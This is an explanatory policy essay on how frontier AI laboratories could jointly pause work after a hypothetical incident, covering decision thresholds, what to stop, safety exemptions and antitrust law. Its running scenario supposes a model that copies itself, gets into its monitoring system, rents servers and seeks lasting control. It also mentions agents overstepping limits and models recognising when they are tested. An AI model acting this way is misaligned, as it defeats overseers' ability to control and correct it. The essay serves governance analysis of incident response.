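The laboratories have also discussed setting up their own body to judge incidents, but in autumn 2026 it was still only a plan. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which relays that report, adds that the body would write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, but that its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. They did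 not expect it to cover Meta at first. Such a body could help by agreeing in advance on the form of an incident report and the standard of evidence. It would be a poor judge of a company outside it, because its founders would be ruling on a competitor. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

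No candidate is both quick and independent enough to judge an incident alone. Outside investigators with standing access to every participant could give a first opinion within days, and a government institute with legal powers could make a fuller finding later.

### What the cause would mean for laboratory B

Suppose investigators have narrowed the cause of A's incident to two possibilities. Either a training practice that A and B share produced the behaviour, or A used a faulty test set-up that rewarded its model for getting round access controls. Before the incident, B estimated a 10% chance that its own model had the same flaw. If the shared practice was the cause, that chance rises to 40%. It stays well below 100% because B's data and other training steps differ. If A's test set-up was the cause, the chance rises only to 12%, because B may have made a similar mistake.

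Whether B should stop depends on how much harm stopping and continuing would each be expected to do. Suppose a four-week stop would do one unit of harm, and four more weeks of work with a flawed model would do five units on average, counting harm to everyone. B should then stop if the chance of a flaw is above 20%, because the expected harm from continuing would be greater than the harm from stopping.

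| What B knows | Chance that B's model has the flaw | Expected harm if B continues | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened yet | 10% | 0.5 | Continue |
| A's faulty test set-up was the cause | 12% | 0.6 | Continue |
| The two causes are equally likely | 26% | 1.3 | Stop |
| A shared training practice was the cause | 40% | 2.0 | Stop |

The 26% is the average of 40% and 12%. On these figures, B should stop if investigators think there is at least a 29% chance that the shared practice explains the incident, even if they think it is the less likely explanation.

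Nobody can confidently measure the five units of harm, and B has reason to choose a lower number. If B counts only the harm to itself, say two units, it will continue unless the chance of a flaw is above 50%, so it would keep working even after investigators had blamed a practice it shares with A. This is a strong argument for agreeing on the threshold before an incident, when no company knows whether it will be in A's position or B's.

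The risk across the industry is also higher than B's own figure, because C trains its models in much the same way and may have the same flaw. If B and C each have a 40% chance of the flaw and these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them has it. The chances probably aren't independent, since a training practice that causes the flaw in one model is likely to cause it in the other, so the true figure is between 40% and 64%.

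### Stopping before the findings are in

The detailed reports appeared more than five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the July attack. A competitor that waited for them would have kept working during that time. With a provisional stop, B would stop on early evidence, then restart or stay stopped depending on the findings. In the example, if the two causes are equally likely, waiting four weeks has an expected loss of 1.3 units, compared with 1 for stopping.

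B could use that time to test its own model. Suppose its test detects the flaw 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no flaw. If B starts from 26% and the test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 10%, where it stood before the incident, and B could reasonably restart. If the test finds the flaw, the chance rises to 83%. But if the model can often tell that it is being tested, so that the test catches only 30% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance only to 21%, still just above the threshold. A provisional stop is therefore much more useful if B already has good tests.

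Many provisional stops would be false alarms. At 26%, B's model would not have the flaw in about three cases out of four. A wasted month is a small loss compared with a takeover, which may be impossible to undo. But if provisional stops came several times a year, companies would start to ignore them or leave the agreement, and a stop might then fail when it was needed. So not every escape from a test environment can trigger a stop. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable limits.

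A workable trigger would rest on the facts that investigators can establish fastest. If evidence from the first few days indicates that the model tried to gain lasting control and that nobody told it to act, the other companies would stop provisionally. They would not wait to learn how often the model would try again or which training step was responsible, because those answers take weeks or months. This trigger would still cause some false alarms and miss some real attempts, such as one that at first looks like ordinary reward hacking. The weekend incident at A would meet this test by about Tuesday if A reported it.

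## Choosing what stops and for how long

By Tuesday, B, C and D would know that they had to stop, but if the instruction was only to "pause AI development", they would not know what to stop. B could keep training its next model while taking the current one away from its researchers, or it could stop the training and let them keep using the current model. The options range from withdrawing a single model to holding back every release.

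| What stops | Risk it reduces | Cost | What leaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model involved | The same model trying again | A loses one model | Other models with the same flaw |
| Models trained the same way | A flaw in a shared method | Some of these models will be sound | Companies that claim to train differently |
| Use of the newest models for AI research | A flawed model tampering with its successor; research speeding up beyond human control | Slower research | Other internal work, such as writing software for customers |
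| Reinforcement learning | Training that rewards a model for seizing control | A main source of recent progress, and a tool for repairing models | Pretraining; use of existing models |
| New pretraining runs | A stronger model arriving before anyone understands the last one | Idle chips and a later next generation | Further training of existing models |
| All releases | Customers running a flawed model | Income from new products | Everything inside the laboratories |

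A provisional stop has to name activities that every company can recognise. Stopping all models trained the same way would best fit the worry about shared flaws, but on Tuesday nobody would know which training step was responsible, and D would say that it trains differently and carry on. Investigators can narrow the stop to a particular method once they find the cause.

A's model attempted the takeover while it was writing software inside the company, so the most urgent thing to stop is unsupervised internal work by the newest models. A ban on using them for AI research would not cover such work if the software was for customers. Halting reinforcement learning would keep laboratories from rewarding the behaviour further, but B may need reinforcement learning to train the flaw out of its model.

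Stopping B's half-finished pretraining run is less urgent. A model in pretraining only learns to predict text and takes no actions, so B could finish the run and lock the model away. Halting pretraining would also leave a lot of progress unstopped. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.2, so a halt would now have more effect. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

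The broadest option, suggested in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to require laboratories to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Laboratories would keep earning money, and an auditor could treat almost any other use as a breach. Some progress would continue, since staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could stockpile training data before the halt. Taken literally, the rule would also leave A no computing power for replaying the weekend.

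### Coordinated pausing after an incident

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023 for models that fail a test. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already released, and stops publishing related research.
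3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls.
5. Work restarts when the models reach a safety threshold, which may be higher than the one that triggered the pause.

If an incident replaces the failed test as the trigger for a pause, somebody has to notice the incident and judge it without a pass mark. The list of activities to pause also needs to include internal use, which would come first in A's case. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a model can be dangerous during internal use, but they expect most risks to require a release and leave internal use off their list.

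The meaning of "similar" changes too. Alaga and Schuett leave it open, suggesting architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. Size and computing power are reasonable guides to whether another model has a dangerous ability but poor guides to whether it would try to take control, which may depend more on what its training rewarded. A small model from B that went through the faulty step could be more worrying than a large one from D that did not.

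The ban on publishing makes sense for a dangerous ability, because details could help others reproduce it. But after a takeover attempt, B needs A's details to check its own model, so A should share more about its training, at least with the other participants. When the pause is due to end, A also has no failed test to retake, so investigators would first have to build one from the incident.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which carry different legal risks:

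- In the voluntary version, companies publish their test results and the public presses them to pause. Only whistleblowers would reveal a breach.
- Under a pausing agreement, the companies sign a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. A company could still pay the penalty and carry on.
- With a shared auditor, one organisation tests every participant's models, tells the others about a failure and decides when they may restart.
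- Under a legal duty, a regulator does the notifying, supervises the investigation and can fine companies that carry on.

They find the shared auditor the most promising option because it is a compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, though they eventually want a legal duty. An incident strengthens the case for a shared auditor, which could start checking B's model as soon as it heard about A's. But an auditor hired only to run scheduled tests would never have seen A's logs from that weekend, so its contracts would also have to cover internal use.

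### The exemption for safety research

Almost any halt needs an exemption for safety research. A has to run its model to find out why it copied itself, and B has to run its own model to test for the same flaw. Alaga and Schuett expect research during a pause to be unusually valuable, since researchers would be studying a real model that poses a real danger.

Choosing what to stop is difficult because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Suppose a developer, as part of its safety research, writes a program that catches its model cheating on coding tasks. If the developer then uses the program to stop rewarding the cheating, the model will probably also become a better programmer. Developers also use reinforcement learning from people's ratings to make models behave well, and this has improved the models' abilities too.

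Alaga and Schuett would limit the computing power and data available for exempt research, and cap how much that research may increase a model's capabilities. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate exempt research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own projects and most projects mix both. It would instead make companies publish the results and most of the code, so a company that did capabilities research under the exemption would do all the work and share the benefit with its competitors. The exempt share of computing power would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and could later rise to 25%.

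Requiring researchers to publish could make their findings less useful, because they may avoid experimenting on a company's real code if they have to reveal it. After a takeover attempt, a published account of how A's model got past its monitoring could also help a thief or end up in the training data of later models. A limit on computing power would be more practical for the first few weeks, because auditors can check it without judging the purpose of every experiment.

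### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90

Anthropic's 14-day rule of November 2026 covers only one of the options in the table, the use of new models for AI research. Amodei wants a longer wait for all frontier laboratories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI) and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

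If a laboratory finishes a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research about 12% of the time, a 60-day wait about half the time, and a 90-day wait about three quarters of the time. AI Futures Project suggests nine months, which would keep research permanently a generation or more behind the newest model.

None of these waits would stop research, because people and older models would carry on with it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year is a rough guide to how much a wait could slow research. According to Tech Trenches, the newsletter that published *Same Song, New Ticker*, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the central estimate, removing all of that extra help would cut the pace from 2 times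 the earlier rate to 1.2. A waiting period would cut it by less, because it removes only the newest model's help. It would have more effect at a company where AI did nearly all the research, which is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent.

Enforcement is weak so far. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this, but the newsletter notes he does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs use the new model.

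Either wait starts when a model finishes training, and B's current model may have finished months before the incident at A. To be useful as a response, the wait would have to start again for every laboratory's newest model when an incident happens.

### How much progress a halt forgoes

Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. If so, a halt of *d* days forgoes a 2^(*d*/122)-fold increase in task length, since four months is about 122 days.

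| Length of halt | Growth forgone |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times |
| Six weeks | 1.27 times |
| 60 days | 1.41 times |
| 90 days | 1.67 times |
| Six months | 2.83 times |

If the best model can do ten-hour tasks when the halt begins, normal progress would have extended that to nearly 13 hours in six weeks and nearly 17 in 90 days.

The trend is poorly measured for the most capable models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that range. A 90-day halt would forgo about one doubling of the time horizon if the true doubling time were three months, or growth by a factor of about 1.3 if it were seven months.

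The table also assumes that all progress stops, which is unlikely. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development computing power. A ban on those runs would leave the other 90% for experiments. If small-scale research kept up a third of the usual progress, a 90-day halt would delay a laboratory by 60 days and forgo growth of 1.41 times instead of 1.67.

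It is better to base the length of the halt on the work that has to be done during it. Anthropic says its six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, so a short stop is enough for some repairs. It would not be enough for A's two months of replays, or for retraining a model without the suspect step.

### A fixed term or an open-ended halt

B and C would find a fixed term easier to accept. C could tell its customers when to expect the delayed model, and neither company would have to trust anyone else to let it restart. But the halt would end on the agreed date even if nobody had found the cause, and a company could spend that time preparing to restart instead of looking for flaws.

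An open-ended halt lasts until the companies meet a condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to this in November 2026. Companies would agree on a limit, based partly on how well a pretrained model predicts text, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor models well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current method, which is to read the reasoning that models write out. Such a condition gives every company a reason to work on the problem, but nobody knows how long the work would take or whether it would succeed, so a company that expected to wait for years might never join.

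Choosing between a fixed and an open-ended pause also determines who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. People who want to continue a fixed pause must persuade the companies to extend it, whereas an open-ended pause lasts until the companies show that they can restart safely. Soon after A's incident, the evidence would be limited and a false alarm fairly likely, so a fixed pause of about four weeks is reasonable. If investigators then traced the attempt to a training practice that B and C share, those companies should have to show that they had fixed it before using it again. Work that did not depend on the practice could restart.

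### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Some opponents argue that temporary pauses achieve little because laboratories would quickly make up the lost ground. Manufacturers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and laboratories could use both as soon as the pause ended. Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an "overhang". In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts asks whether a laboratory that resumed large training runs would return to its old rate of growth or catch up to where it would have been without a pause.

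Suppose B stops for 90 days. If it then progresses at its old rate, every later advance arrives 90 days late. If it instead catches up within 60 days of resuming, the length of task its models can do must grow by a factor of 2.35 in that time, against 1.41 normally. That length would double about every seven weeks instead of every four months, and B's safety staff would have to keep up.

felipecalerof argues on these grounds against short pauses that come too early. The most valuable time for safety work, in this view, is when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real problem. A six-month pause that ended before that stage would add no time to it, and might even shorten it if the catch-up happened then. This is a good argument against pausing on an arbitrary date. It is weaker after a takeover attempt, which is a strong sign that the dangerous stage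 has begun, and which gives researchers a real case to study.

The pause could still be worthwhile even if progress later caught up completely. Larsen and colleagues note that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. The pause could leave everyone worse off if B used its 90 days only to collect chips and ideas, but if B found and removed a flaw in that time, the rush afterwards would at least start from a safer model. Nobody has measured how large the jump would be, and the pauses of 2026 were too short and partial to show it.

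The size of the jump would depend partly on what stopped. A ban on releases would leave laboratories holding finished models, while under a ban on pretraining runs researchers could still improve the methods for the next run. If the computing power for all capabilities research were limited, fewer new ideas would build up, though companies would still accumulate chips. For a four-week stop, the choice makes little difference, and B could reasonably finish its pretraining run. For a halt of several months, pretraining and most capabilities experiments would have to stop too.

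Laboratories could also restart gradually, under a ceiling on computing power that rises over time, as felipecalerof recommends. If the ceiling held B to its old rate of growth, B would remain delayed by the full 90 days. But B would still be able to build more than it was allowed to, and would still be tempted to break the agreement.

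## Agreeing to pause without breaking antitrust law

If, before A's incident, B, C and D had signed a contract specifying what triggers a pause, which work stops and the penalty for continuing, they could all stop on Tuesday. But that contract might be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less, and companies that agree to pause together are doing that, even if their reason is public safety.

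### The rules on agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two tests. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, which can take years of evidence about the market. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement outright, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or limit output. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by explaining why they made it.

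Limits on output are on that list because they raise prices. If three carmakers each agree to build a fifth fewer cars, cars become scarce and the companies can charge more. AI models don't become scarce in the same way, but their makers can sell customers less by improving the models more slowly. If B, C and D all delay their next models by three months, subscribers pay the same price for older models and can't switch to a better one. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production.

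The government can prosecute a breach as a crime, with prison terms of up to ten years, but it mostly reserves this for secret cartels. A public pause is more likely to bring civil suits. Customers who win can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Three Supreme Court cases show how a judge might treat a pause.

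In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price for a job, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence and held that, under the rule of reason, companies may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. This is the most awkward precedent for a pause, because B and C would be arguing that competition pushes them to build dangerous models.

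In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court left a little more room for agreements between competitors. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court said that limits on price and output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still found the television plan illegal. AI laboratories would struggle even to qualify for this exception, since each can build and sell models without the others' agreement.

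In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve representation, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, regardless of any benefit. The lawyers could lobby the city together, but they could not jointly refuse cases to force it to raise their fees. Similarly, B and C could jointly ask Congress for a law on AI safety, but agreeing to stop training until Congress passed one would be risky.

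In all three cases the defendants stood to gain financially, and nobody feared a catastrophe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. But the company's lawyers would have to rely on that leniency before any court had ruled on the question. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to make such exceptions. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) it unanimously refused to relax the rules for an organisation that claimed socially important aims, and said that such requests should go to Congress.

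The laboratories would have a better argument if the stop were part of a joint project. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate collaboration needs in order to work. Suppose A, B and C jointly investigate a suspect training step and agree not to use it until their tests are finished. They could argue that the restriction protects the investigation and ends with it. That argument might justify a four-week pause on one training method, but a general halt in research would be much harder to justify this way.

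### Four ways to stop, from safest to riskiest

| What the companies do | Is there an agreement to limit output? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| B stops on its own | No | Low |
| A sends the others technical facts about the incident | No, if they agree only to share facts | Low to moderate, depending on the facts |
| B and C each hire the same auditor, who can stop both if one fails | Arguably | Moderate to high |
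| B, C and D sign a pause | Yes | High, and the per se rule may apply |

**Stopping alone.** Section 1 requires an agreement, so B can stop whenever it likes, and C can stop after reading about B's decision in the newspaper. The legal risk rises if they speak privately first, or if B promises to pause if other developers verifiably do the same. Anthropic came close to such a promise in its essay on recursive self-improvement, which Felstead quotes, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. A plaintiff could call such a statement an offer and a competitor's matching pause an acceptance. B would be safer announcing that it will stop until its own model passes certain tests, without mentioning C.

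The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if companies did it properly. In an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, a law firm calls this a useful template for sharing facts about dangerous AI behaviour. A could tell B which commands its model used, how it got into the monitoring system and what kind of servers it rented. The firm considers it riskier legally to share release dates, investment in training or the pace of development.

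B needs to know about the suspect training step to check its own model, but the step may also be one of A's commercial secrets. A could give the details to an outside investigator, or to a few safety staff at B who have no say in B's products.

In the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a signed agreement to pause, but notes that one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Separate contracts can also be part of a conspiracy among competitors. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us made separate deals with toy manufacturers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The FTC found that the manufacturers had also conspired with one another, because each had agreed on condition that its competitors did the same, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2000.

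An auditor who stopped only the companies whose own models failed testing would have a stronger antitrust defense. But company B would then keep working until its tests were complete, with no provisional stop in the first few days.

The features that make a signed pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Felstead lists commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification, and consequences for breaking the deal. Suppose B must pay $1 billion if it restarts early. That clause gives C more reason to trust B and stop too, but it also gives a plaintiff written proof that B and C agreed to limit their output.

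This is a serious problem for the provisional stop, which works best if the companies agree on the trigger in advance. To get round it, each company could publish its own policy. B could announce that it will restrict internal use of its newest model for four weeks if independent investigators find good evidence of a takeover attempt at a laboratory with similar training methods. C could adopt a policy of its own. If they write these policies separately, there is no agreement, but there is also no penalty if B abandons its policy on the day it is needed. If their lawyers negotiate matching texts, B and C are back to something like a contract.

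### Buist v. Anthropic

A slowdown has already led to a lawsuit, although the companies had promised much less than a pause. On 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives of leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) describes them as AI users in Florida and California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and claim that the companies made their subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

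*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case built on executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptances. They also cite his remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

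The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. After *Professional Engineers*, they don't need to.

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty may be showing what the companies agreed to do. Companies can say that development should be slower without promising to train a smaller model or release it later. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post of 12 September, in which his firm commitment was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which does not require slowing development.

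The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories called on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. But employees signed that statement, and the law generally protects people who jointly ask the government to act.

The plaintiffs will also have difficulty proving that subscribers lost anything. OpenAI's August pauses came before the executives' statements, and the company gave its own reasons for pausing. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon less than two weeks after the lawsuit was filed. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good ChatGPT or Claude would have been without the alleged deal.

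The case could still become stronger if it gets past the early stages, because the plaintiffs can then demand internal documents, including records of the talks Lehane mentioned. A joint pause after a takeover attempt would give future plaintiffs much of what the current ones lack, such as a clear start date, a list of stopped work and a delayed product.

SpaceXAI has tried to leave the shared case and to send the plaintiffs' claims to a private arbitrator. On 27 October, the plaintiffs asked the judge to keep the company in the case and argued against arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November. The ruling did not decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether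 it was illegal.

Even these plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### Whether the laboratories need an exemption

Amodei has asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The industry may since have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

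Four current and former antitrust officials, all quoted in the Mondaq article, doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use it to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also questioned whether the companies were sincere in asking for both. Lina Khan, his predecessor, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any lab with a concern to come and see him. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly headed that division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

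Hanley and Rao (2026) are harsher. Their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is less suspicious of the companies but also thinks they can already do more than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* identifies several existing routes with different degrees of protection.

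The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, though at least one was open to an exemption. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle the problem under existing law. A third objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the *Professional Engineers* ruling may forbid it.

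The fear that companies will misuse safety cooperation is reasonable. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, notes that companies that help set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor may release its model. Its example of a group with privileged access is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let only members use its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws. In the invented case, B and C could insist on safety tests that suited their own methods and kept D's different kind of model off the market.

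But the officials' reassurances mostly concern safety research, joint testing and sharing information about threats. None of the four said that competitors may agree to stop work. The Mondaq article itself distinguishes safety collaboration from a coordinated slowdown, which it warns may raise greater concerns. Even if officials said they would not sue, private parties still could. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that Congress add protections for safety collaboration or copy the exemption it created for sharing cybersecurity information.

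On balance, the laboratories don't need an exemption to investigate an incident together, but they probably do need some legal protection to sign a binding pause. Congress could keep that protection narrow by covering only a pause that starts with an independent investigator's finding, ends on a fixed date unless a government body extends it, and is open to every frontier laboratory on the same terms. Companies that discussed prices or divided up customers would get no protection. Felstead also wants a narrow mechanism and opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies.

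### How quickly legal protection could arrive

| Route | What it could do | Could customers still sue? | Likely speed after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | State whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a plan | Yes | Usually months, but possibly about a week |
| New agency guidance | Describe the kinds of cooperation the agencies accept | Yes | Days for a short statement if the agencies were ready; much longer for full guidelines |
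| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee the rule of reason for joint research and limit damages | Yes | Work can start at once, with notice to the agencies within 90 days |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Give companies a defence for joint action the government sponsors | Yes, but the companies would have a defence | Probably months |
| New exemption | Protect whatever Congress specifies | Only where Congress allows it | Weeks at best, and possibly years |

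**A business review letter** is the Justice Department's answer to a company that asks whether a proposed plan would lead to an enforcement action. It doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a court might find its reasoning persuasive. Answers normally take months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. They could do the same after a takeover attempt, but the laboratories would need a draft plan ready, because two days is too short to write one and get an answer.

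**New guidance** has been slow to come. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for ideas about a replacement in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Mondaq article says the Justice Department was considering updated guidance in the autumn. In April, Omeed Assefi, who then ran the department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

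Bringing back the old guidelines would not help much. They offered one safe zone to collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and another to joint research that left at least three independent competing efforts. An industry-wide pause would fail both tests because it is supposed to include nearly everyone. The safe zones also excluded agreements that were illegal per se. New guidance would have to say explicitly when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, as Felstead recommends.

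**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** is the most useful existing law for an investigation. It protects joint research, including experiments and testing, from the per se rule. If the members notify the agencies within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research or the products they sell, so Holland & Knight calls its protection partial. It would cover a joint study by A, B and C of why the model copied itself, but not an agreement to shut down one another's training runs.

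**The Defense Production Act** could offer broader protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to help with national defence, and companies can use the Act as a legal defence if they are sued under federal or state antitrust law. The government would have to decide that a takeover attempt threatened national defence, and approve the plan to pause. This could take months. An agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency.

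Without such a legal basis, government mediation would protect the companies much less than Amodei's request may suggest. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. If an official invited B, C and D to the White House and urged them to pause, the companies could still face a lawsuit unless a statute protected them.

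Congress could solve the problem most completely, either by exempting a pause from antitrust law or by requiring laboratories to stop when certain conditions are met. Companies that obey a binding legal order are not conspiring. Congress can act quickly in a crisis, as it did when it passed a rescue package for airlines within two weeks of the attacks of September 2001. But an antitrust exemption for some of the world's most valuable companies would probably meet more resistance than money for a struggling industry did.

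### Europe and the United Kingdom

An agreement that satisfied American law could still break EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development, which is close to a description of a pause. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the rules can apply to American laboratories that sell in Europe.

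European law, however, is more willing than American law to consider other benefits. It allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission approved a deal in which washing-machine makers stopped producing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. B and C could argue that a safety pause benefits the public in a similar way. But the manufacturers kept selling better machines, whereas a broad pause might leave customers with no improved AI models.

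The UK's Competition Act has almost the same prohibition and the same maximum fine. It also offers a faster remedy: a minister can exclude an agreement from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets cooperate on supplies. It did so within about ten days of announcing the plan, and it backdated the protection. A UK exclusion could not protect the companies it covers from a lawsuit in California.

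### The first two days

When A reports the weekend's events on Tuesday, B, C and D have no time to obtain a letter or a new law, but they can still do a lot.

A can send all three the same technical description of what its model did. B and C can run the scenario on their own models that afternoon and tell A and the investigators whether they saw the same behaviour. Lawyers should sit in on any joint call and keep it to those facts. If the companies want to keep testing together, they can set up a joint research project on Wednesday and notify the agencies later.

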